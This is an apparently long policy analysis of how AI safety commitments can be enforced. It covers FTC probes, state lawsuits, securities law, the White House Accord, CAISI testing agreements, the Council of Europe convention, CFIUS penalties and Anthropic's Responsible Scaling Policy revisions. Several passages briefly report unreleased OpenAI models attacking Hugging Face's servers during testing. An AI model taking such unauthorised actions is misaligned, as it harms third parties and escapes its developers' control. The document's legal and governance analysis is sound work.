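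This argument is sound but limited, because the FTC would be enforcing the ban on deception, not the pledge. A company could avoid a charge by publicly withdrawing its promise before acting differently, and it could break a promise that no consumer cared about without breaking this law. The FTC would also need a promise precise enough to prove false, and the 2023 commitments were vague. The White House Accord of September 2026 may be even harder to use, because it mostly states what the companies "believe" they "should" do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls those words unfalsifiable.

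According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC now concentrates on concrete misrepresentations about what AI products can do, and has signalled that it won't restrict tools just because someone could misuse them. A complaint that a company falsely said a particular safeguard was running would fit this approach, but a complaint that it had been careless about catastrophic risk in general would not.

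### The FTC's 2026 inquiry and the state lawsuits

The FTC began investigating AI developers before OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, according to an unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The source said the agency would look for unfair and deceptive practices, probably including harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control, and would seek testimony from senior executives. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in September, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, that METR is also a subject of the inquiry.

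By mid-October the FTC had sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands, and an agency spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). They matter even if the FTC never brings a case, because the agency can use them to obtain internal test results and messages that outsiders otherwise couldn't see. In the example, such records could show when executives decided to abandon the pause.

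The FTC has asked about safety claims before. In 2023 it demanded that OpenAI hand over its public statements about its products' abilities, limitations and risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. The new inquiry has more political attention. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how to apply existing liability laws to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But the inquiry reportedly focuses on recent incidents and harm to consumers, and it may produce nothing about pause commitments.

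Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. The states also mention cybersecurity incidents in their complaints, and Arizona argues that commercial priorities have displaced OpenAI's original mission. Arkansas has asked for restrictions on testing advanced AI, according to Katz's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

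California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The suit alleges deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety, and courts can order whoever causes it to stop. The state wouldn't need to show that a company broke a promise, so the company couldn't defeat the nuisance claim by amending its framework first. But the state would have to persuade a court to extend an old doctrine to AI development.

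The child-safety claims probably give the states their strongest evidence, because those claims concern a product people already use and harms that families say have already happened. A state that wanted to punish a company for breaking a pause commitment would have to show why ordinary customers cared about the commitment.

### Securities fraud

Investors often care about things that customers ignore, so a safety promise that doesn't affect chatbot sales might still affect the developer's share price. But courts regularly dismiss investors' legal claims based on general statements of principle, calling such statements "puffery", meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

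In Singh v. Cigna, for example, the American health insurer Cigna had stressed to employees in its code of ethics the importance of following the law. It had also said in annual reports that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In January 2016 regulators found serious violations and barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans. The share price fell, and investors sued.

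The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019. It considered the code of ethics a standard example of puffery. It also found the statements in the annual reports generic, and Cigna had surrounded them with warnings that the rules were complicated and likely to change. The court concluded that a reasonable investor would not have read them as assurances that the company was complying.

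Investors can have a stronger case when a company's safety claims include specific facts. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Investors alleged that Massey had published misleadingly low injury rates while claiming to put safety first. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. An investor can check an injury rate against company records, but not a declaration that safety matters.

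System cards and risk reports therefore expose AI developers to more legal risk than the frameworks themselves. "We take catastrophic risk seriously" is probably puffery, but "This model scored below our threshold, and we have installed these safeguards" is a factual claim that could be false. A promise to pause falls in between because it is specific but concerns the future. Federal law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they include meaningful warnings, though not statements a company makes in its initial public offering.

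If the developer in the example amends its framework before releasing the model, investors have a weak claim, because it made the January promise honestly and then told the market that it had changed its mind. If it releases the model while its annual report still says that it follows the framework, investors can point to a false statement of fact. They would still have to show that the false statement cost them money when the truth came out. A company usually breaks a pause commitment because it expects to profit from the model, so the share price might rise on the news. Investors would then have no loss to recover, even if the release put everyone else in more danger.

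Securities law also works better against listed companies, because courts presume that investors relied on a market price that reflected the false statement. Investors in a private company must show that they relied on the statement themselves. Google, Meta and Microsoft are already listed, and OpenAI was preparing for a listing at the end of 2026, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. A listing would let many more people sue OpenAI over its safety statements, although they would be suing to recover their own losses.

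### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that faces lawsuits for breaking its promises may respond by making fewer promises. After losing in California's Supreme Court, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report, citing the ruling. An AI developer's lawyers could advise it to remove its thresholds, replace "will" with "aims to", and publish less about its tests. Outsiders would then know less about the risks, and employees would lose a commitment they could use to argue for more safety work. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy helped employees in this way.

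Penalties discourage some developers from making promises, but they also make the remaining promises more informative. Suppose that a pause commitment is worth 1 to a developer because it attracts staff and customers, and that breaking it brings a penalty of 5. If the developer's chance of breaking the promise is *p*, making it yields 1 − 5*p* on average, so the developer will make it only if *p* is below 0.2. Without penalties, every developer gains by making the promise, including those that expect to break it, so outsiders learn nothing from it.

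Liability discourages some promises that the public is better off without, because they create a false sense of security that can persuade people to join a company, buy its products or oppose a law. But the penalty would also deter an honest developer from publishing its plans if it sees a 30% chance of breaking its promise because it doesn't know what safeguards will be possible in two years. That would be a real loss, especially if the plans had influenced the developer's own staff.

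Courts and regulators can reduce this drawback by punishing false claims about tests a company has run and safeguards it has installed, while protecting honest plans that come with clear warnings. Securities law already does something like this. A developer could then say what it intended to do without guaranteeing it, but would have to announce a change of plan before acting on it. However, it could still drop its pause commitment whenever keeping it became expensive.

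Nike's silence was also temporary. In 2005, after the settlement and the change in California law, it published another report and listed more than 700 factories that made its products. Its lower legal risk may explain this openness, but so may strong pressure from customers and campaigners. AI developers may face similar pressure from business customers and insurers, who can refuse to deal with a company that won't describe its safeguards. A statute that requires developers to publish frameworks prevents them from staying silent, though they can still choose vaguer wording.

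## What can be done when a negotiated agreement is broken

Negotiating an agreement doesn't by itself give anyone a way to enforce it. A government that helped write a commitment knows what the company agreed to, but may still have nowhere to take a complaint. Enforcement depends on whether the parties worded the promise as a duty, who may complain of a breach, who decides whether there was one, and what that body can order.

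The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has to meet a similar test when it negotiates agreements. It reviews deals that could give foreigners influence over sensitive American businesses, and it can let a risky deal go ahead if the companies sign an agreement that reduces the risk. By law, that agreement must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee, applied this test to the White House Accord of September 2026 in a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He wrote that the Accord contained promising ideas but left others to make them enforceable.

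### The dialogue between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They announced this in separate statements and gave the talks different names. They mainly agreed to keep talking, so a country would break the agreement by missing meetings or by staying silent about a serious incident. The other country could protest or stop sharing its own information. No third party can decide who was at fault or order a remedy.

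The direct telephone link that the American and Chinese defence ministries have had since 2008 shows how hard it is to make the other side use such a channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister. China refused, and the Pentagon could do little except say so in public.

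Silence could also be accidental. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the September deal, lists about ten American bodies with some role in governing frontier AI. None is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or talking with China about reducing risks. In China, responsibility is similarly spread across ministries, and no body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If an American developer's agents attacked a Chinese company, several offices in Washington might each assume that another had made the call. Chayes and Chayes would call this a problem of capacity, and naming one responsible office on each side would probably help more than a penalty.

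### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The document is one page long and describes four layers of control:

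- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them

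The structure is sensible. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies already rely on independent audits, because managers shouldn't be the only people who judge whether their own controls work.

The wording is much weaker than the structure. The words "believe" and "should" introduce the four layers, and Martin says any government lawyer would strike them from a CFIUS agreement. A company could adopt none of the layers and still truthfully say it believes it should. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

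One sentence in the accord is firmer than this criticism suggests. The companies also state that they "are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the text. A critic could fairly quote that sentence at a company that did nothing, but it would be hard to say what a company had to do to comply. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports a complaint from Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI regulation, that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer any way to measure them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies also have no common auditor or agreed method of testing. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and decide what to show it.

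Even with better wording, the Accord would have had no one to enforce it, because the signatories named no agency to supervise compliance and set no penalties. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution usually has courts to enforce it.

The companies may run more legal risk by keeping the Accord's clearest promise than by breaking the others, because rivals who meet to agree on standards can attract antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that federal antitrust officials would not challenge such coordination, but even that would not stop private lawsuits.

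The companies set themselves deadlines on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

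These dates make the Accord much more precise. On 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that falsely says yes might face a deception claim from the FTC. A company that says no has broken its promise, but the promise carries no penalty. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, because a company that aimed to hold the meeting and failed has kept it. Outsiders can't learn from any of the dates whether the auditor can see everything it needs, or what happens if it finds a serious problem.

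The government could raise a missed deadline through the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Four senior officials lead the force. Their report is due around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline, so they could use it to say publicly which companies had complied. However, the force's announced job does not include the power to rule on a breach.

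Public criticism may not be enough, because the Accord doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives. In terms of the two-developer game, it lets each side say it believes in restraint but doesn't change the payoffs. Martin argues that a company will slow down only if safety failures hurt it more than falling behind would. Slowing down means moving money, staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer, which is hard for companies that are losing money. He cites a leaked filing that shows Anthropic losing $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion.

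### Testing agreements with the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic each made a more specific promise in August 2024, when they signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a small technical body in the Commerce Department that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on testing the models and reducing their risks.

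A promise of access is much easier to check than a promise of robust controls. CAISI's staff know whether a company has given them a model, and they have the technical skill to notice if the access is too limited to be useful. The testing agreements therefore rank above the Accord. But the announcement of the agreements mentioned no penalty for withholding a model and no power to stop a release. If a company refused access, CAISI could complain to the company, tell other officials, or end the arrangement, though ending it would leave the government knowing even less.

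The agreements have produced useful work anyway. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer during a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Nobody needed to enforce the agreement because OpenAI had good reason to accept expert security testing.

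This is the shallow cooperation that Downs and colleagues described. The agreements would be tested by a different sort of finding, such as a danger that the company could fix only by delaying a profitable model for six months. In that case, CAISI could only advise the company to wait.

In June 2026, Trump ordered a further process for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring describe it as voluntary, and Asia Society adds that it is incomplete and that several agencies are competing to run it. Companies that take part will give the government more information but no power to block a release. That information could matter a good deal if Congress later passes a law.

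### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first AI treaty designed to bind the states that join. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign.

Signing the convention only shows that a state intends to join. A state accepts the convention's duties when it ratifies, but those duties apply only once the convention is in force. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, the convention did not have enough ratifications. The Council's Treaty Office publishes the current list.

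The negotiators used mandatory wording. Each party "shall" adopt or maintain measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI systems. It must require assessments of AI risks, make remedies available to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and set up independent oversight. It must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban. But a party may "maintain" existing measures, so a government that thinks its laws are already good enough can ratify and change very little.

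The convention is looser on private companies. Its rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. This was a compromise between the United States, one of the most important parties to the negotiations, which wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state decided otherwise, and the EU, which wanted companies included. The US position shows that an outside party doesn't always make an agreement stricter.

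Three exceptions also matter for frontier AI:

- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

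The research exception would cover much of what worries people about frontier developers. For example, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased and still being tested. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers interferes with somebody's rights, but this isn't obviously the kind of case the negotiators had in mind.

A state that ratifies the convention must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If it then ignored the convention, the other states would have some evidence and could raise the matter at the conference. If the states disagreed about what the convention requires, they would have to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method that they all accepted. The convention creates no court and no fine. People can take a government to the European Court of Human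 Rights, but that court applies the older European Convention on Human Rights, which the United States has not joined.

The convention therefore creates a stronger duty than the CAISI agreements, although on present evidence a call from CAISI is more likely than the convention to make a company change a model. The convention ranks higher here because a parliament or court could eventually make its duties enforceable, which nobody can do for a memorandum that both sides regard as voluntary.

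### Why a treaty binds states rather than companies

A treaty is a promise between states, so a company that does what the treaty forbids usually hasn't broken it. The company's government may have broken it by failing to stop the company. Other states can then complain to that government, but neither they nor the people the company harmed can sue the company under the treaty. To hold companies to the states' promise, someone has to turn it into a rule that applies to them.

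In some countries, courts can apply a treaty term directly, without waiting for the legislature to pass a law. Such a term is called *self-executing*. Dutch courts apply some treaty terms this way, but British courts don't, because only Parliament can change the law in Britain. The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American judges enforce a term without a statute only if they conclude that it was meant to be self-executing.

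The leading case is Medellín v. Texas. In 1993, Texas police arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for a double murder in Houston. A treaty on consular relations required them to tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, but they never did, and a jury sentenced him to death. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice over his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. The court ruled in 2004 that the United States had violated the treaty and had to review the convictions and sentences.

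Mexico was in a far better position than anyone is under an AI agreement. The United States had accepted a clear duty, Mexico was entitled to complain, and an international court had decided the case and ordered a remedy. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three.

The decision depended largely on the wording of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise of future action by the government, not as an instruction to American judges. He also noted that the Charter's remedy for a state that disobeys is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Congress could have passed a law to carry out the judgment but had not, and the president could not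 make one by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August.

The United States remained in breach of its duty to Mexico, which shows that an international obligation can be binding and still fail to protect the person it was meant to protect. An American court would almost certainly treat the Council of Europe convention as not self-executing, because it requires governments to adopt measures. A treaty like the MIRI draft would have the same problem. If inspectors confirmed that an American developer had exceeded the limit on training, the developer could reply that no American statute had set one. Unless the negotiators required each country to pass the necessary laws before the treaty took effect, its most important duties might bind only governments.

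### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

State officials can sometimes get firmer terms from a company than a treaty would contain, if the company needs something from them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its main business into a public benefit corporation that could raise money more easily. A charity controlled the business, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to block the change. They negotiated with the company for more than a year. In October 2025 Delaware stated that it did not object, on conditions OpenAI had accepted, and California signed a memorandum of understanding.

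Several of the conditions concern safety. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the charity's board can require the business to reduce risks, and can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own release standards. The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board. OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about major changes to its governance.

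These terms are much more like law than those of the Accord. The attorneys general can complain without overcoming the obstacle that most donors face, because supervising charities is already their job. They can demand records and take a breach to a state court. A judge in a charity case can order directors to follow the charity's purpose, and in serious cases can remove them or protect the charity's assets. It is less certain how far a judge would enforce the detailed 2025 terms, since one document is a statement of no objection and the other is a memorandum. The attorneys general could still rely on charity law itself, which gave them their bargaining power.

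The largest gap is that the undertakings don't say when the safety committee must use its power to halt a release. In the example of a developer that releases a model in June although its safeguards are a year away, the committee could review the evidence and allow the release without necessarily breaching the undertakings. The state would need to show that the business's directors had considered revenue when they were allowed to consider only the mission. Directors seldom write that down, and they could say that releasing the model served the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals.

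Nobody outside the two states' governments can enforce the terms either, so they would go unenforced if an attorney general lost interest or wanted to keep a large employer happy. This is a real concern in California, whose attorney general also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state. But California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The reported claims are deception and public nuisance, so the case may never test the 2025 undertakings, but it suggests that the state is willing to confront the company.

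### National security agreements under CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates from a stronger position than the attorneys general. The Treasury leads it, and its members include the Justice, Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. If the committee and the companies can't agree on terms that make a foreign investment safe, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. Presidents made four such decisions across 2024 and 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). Companies can abandon a deal if they dislike the terms, but they can't complete it and ignore them.

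Most investors never have to negotiate. The law firm counts security terms in 12% of the full notices filed in 2025, the same share as the year before. But the agreements often last for years, so they build up, and Freshfields, another law firm, reports that CFIUS was monitoring 242 of them at the end of 2024. A typical agreement might require a company to store data in the United States, keep foreign owners out of certain systems, appoint a government-approved security officer, and pay for an independent auditor. Unlike the auditors under the Accord, this auditor usually reports to the government as well as to the company.

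Companies may have little room to negotiate with CFIUS. Under a rule from November 2024, it may give them as little as three business days to answer its proposed terms, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Companies agree under the threat that the president will block the deal, and the statute bars courts from reviewing that decision. Takiguchi (2026) argues that courts should be able to examine its substance. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but that ruling covers the president's procedure, not the merits of the decision.

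### How CFIUS penalised T-Mobile

The case of T-Mobile, an American mobile phone company, shows each step from a negotiated term to a penalty. T-Mobile's main owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom, so CFIUS had to approve its merger with its rival Sprint, a deal worth about $26 billion. T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018.

T-Mobile's agreement required it to protect certain sensitive data from unauthorised access and to report incidents promptly. The full text is confidential, but CFIUS described these as obligations under a material provision, and nobody had to argue about whether the company was bound to comply or only believed that it should.

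T-Mobile completed its merger with Sprint in April 2020. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to some of the data, and failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. T-Mobile said that technical problems while it was combining the two companies' systems had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data never left the law enforcement community.

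CFIUS decided the case itself and concluded that the violations had harmed national security. A penalized company can ask the committee to reconsider the penalty. If the company still refuses to pay, the government has to sue in federal court to collect.

T-Mobile paid a $60 million penalty, which the Treasury announced in August 2024. It was the largest penalty CFIUS had ever imposed, and the committee publicly named the penalized company for the first time.

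So the government can penalize a company for breaking a negotiated duty, even a large company with a plausible excuse. But the $60 million penalty was small for T-Mobile, which took in about that much every seven hours in 2023, when its revenue was about $79 billion. If a company thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, a $60 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $30 million to it. The rules at the time allowed a penalty for each violation of up to $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater, so in theory CFIUS could have asked for billions. It has since raised the $250,000 figure to $5 million. For a deliberate and serious breach that nothing else can remedy, CFIUS can also reopen its review, which could end with the president ordering the owners to sell.

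The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) imposed only two penalties between its creation in 1975 and 2022, then several in 2023 and 2024. The increase came from officials putting more effort into enforcement, not from a new law, and that effort could fade. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the committee's proposed terms have become less well developed, with less oversight from senior career officials, and that negotiations are taking longer. Vague terms drafted in a hurry in 2026 may be hard to enforce in 2030.

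CFIUS also isn't a neutral judge, because it negotiates the terms, watches for breaches, decides whether one has occurred and sets the penalty. This makes enforcement quicker than in court, but T-Mobile's customers had no part in it and can't bring a case if the committee doesn't. A company also has some reason to fear unfair treatment, since it may need the committee's approval for its next deal.

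Agreements of this kind can't cover every danger from AI. CFIUS can act only where there is a foreign investment, so it couldn't impose terms on a developer with only American investors. It can also address only the national security risks that arise from the investment. If a foreign fund bought an influential stake in an American developer, the committee might make the developer protect its model weights from the investor, but it couldn't use the deal to make the developer pause training because a model had become too good at biology.

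T-Mobile needed permission to merge and OpenAI needed two states not to object to its restructuring, so both accepted duties that they would probably not have volunteered. The companies that signed the Accord were not waiting for any approval. A government that wanted stronger terms from them would need to control something they wanted, such as a licence or a large contract, and set the terms before granting it. A fine on the scale of T-Mobile's $60 million would not be enough, because even at Anthropic's 2025 revenue a developer would take in that much in about five days.

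### The six instruments compared

| Instrument | Is it worded as a duty? | Who may complain? | Who decides? | What can they order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Only to keep talking | Either government | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Mostly "believe" and "should", with some firmer dates since December 2026 | Anyone may criticise, but nobody has a right to a ruling | Nobody | Nothing |
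| CAISI testing agreements | A specific but voluntary promise of access | CAISI | Nobody outside the agreement | Nothing, though either side can stop cooperating |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that have ratified, once it is in force | Other member states, and individuals where national law allows | The states, by negotiation, or national courts applying national law | Nothing under the treaty itself |
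| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings | Yes on governance, but halting a release is a power and not a duty | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | A state court | Probably changes to governance and protection of charitable assets |
| CFIUS agreements | Yes | CFIUS and the agencies that monitor the agreement | CFIUS, with a federal court if the company refuses to pay | Penalties up to the value of the deal or more, corrective steps and, in extreme cases, a sale |

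## How commitments are amended, suspended and left

Every remedy in that comparison depends on the promise still being in force. The developer in the earlier example could avoid most legal claims by deleting its pause commitment two weeks before releasing the model. A company that can lawfully amend a promise may never need to break it. So it matters how much warning a party must give before it changes or leaves a commitment, whose agreement it needs, and what it must tell the public.

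### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't apply the safeguards its next models would need. It allowed one exception, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

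The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A rival no longer had to be close to causing a catastrophe, as in the 2023 wording, but only close to building a dangerous model with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, which could happen through ordinary competition. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

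The pause commitment therefore had a large exception for 16 months before Anthropic removed the commitment altogether. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, worry less about the removal than some critics do, partly because of this exception and partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But few readers check a safety policy's footnotes, and Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

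Anthropic also loosened some rules after failing to follow them. In a review of its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged that neither lapse had put anyone at much risk. In October 2024 it dropped both the fixed margin and the three-month testing interval. Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes, but a regulated company would have had to persuade a regulator that its reasons were sound.

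Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also stopped promising to define the tests for each higher level of danger before it built models at the level below. In May it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

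After all of this, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the central promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that sentence on 24 February 2026, for the competitive reasons Karnofsky gave. It also moved protection against theft by states from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

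Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, with an exception that let it lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same behaviour in a close race, but the old one would have required Anthropic to announce that it was using the exception.

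Version 3.0 also removed a duty that Anthropic was about to face. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to show how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but said that reaching it was getting harder to rule out. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so it did much of the work the duty would have required. But under the new policy, its next model could cross the old threshold without triggering any duty.

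### Five versions in 134 days

Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the first 29 months, then five more in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Removes the pause commitment and adds Risk Reports and a roadmap | Weaker on pausing and future security, stronger on disclosure |
| 3.1, 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research and confirms that Anthropic may pause when no rule requires it | About the same |
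| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefines automated research again, limits who sees full Risk Reports, and requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something | Weaker on the threshold and on access for staff, slightly stronger on publicity |

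It is hard to say whether the May change made the threshold stricter or looser overall. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The change made the threshold stricter by including weapons only comparable to COVID-19. But the model now had to be able to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work, and a model could give significant help without being able to do that.

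The July change to the automated research threshold matters more, because Anthropic's strongest remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross it. One way to cross it is to double the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined that doubling more exactly. It means making two years' progress in one, so if AI normally improves by a factor of 9 in a year, it would instead improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

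The April version compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July version, also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose the fastest past rate was a factor of 9 a year, but progress without AI's help would now have slowed to a factor of 3. If AI brings it back up to 9, it has doubled the rate, because two years of progress at the slower rate would give 3 × 3 = 9. That could have met the April definition, but the July definition requires a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 a year.

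Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI which only offsets a slowdown elsewhere isn't evidence of it. That explanation is reasonable, but a company that had negotiated the definition with a government would have had to convince the government too, and the April wording would have stayed in force until then.

Anthropic still declared that it had met the threshold under the new definition, in the November 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The company based this on what it expected from future models and said that it had not yet observed the acceleration. The blogger argues that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released the day before, may already have qualified. One estimate put progress at 1.88 times the normal rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62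 to 2.28, which includes a doubling.

The declaration activates the promises that depend on competitors, and it requires an outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts its Risk Report on such a model. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Under the 2025 policy, a much lower level of automation would already have required the company to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must see the complete Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it listed, so 200 is about 4%. The company says some details are too sensitive to share widely. The change still weakens one of the few checks on the policy, since staff who can't read the full report are less able to object to it.

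### Who has to approve a change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must record the differences in a change log and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance warning.

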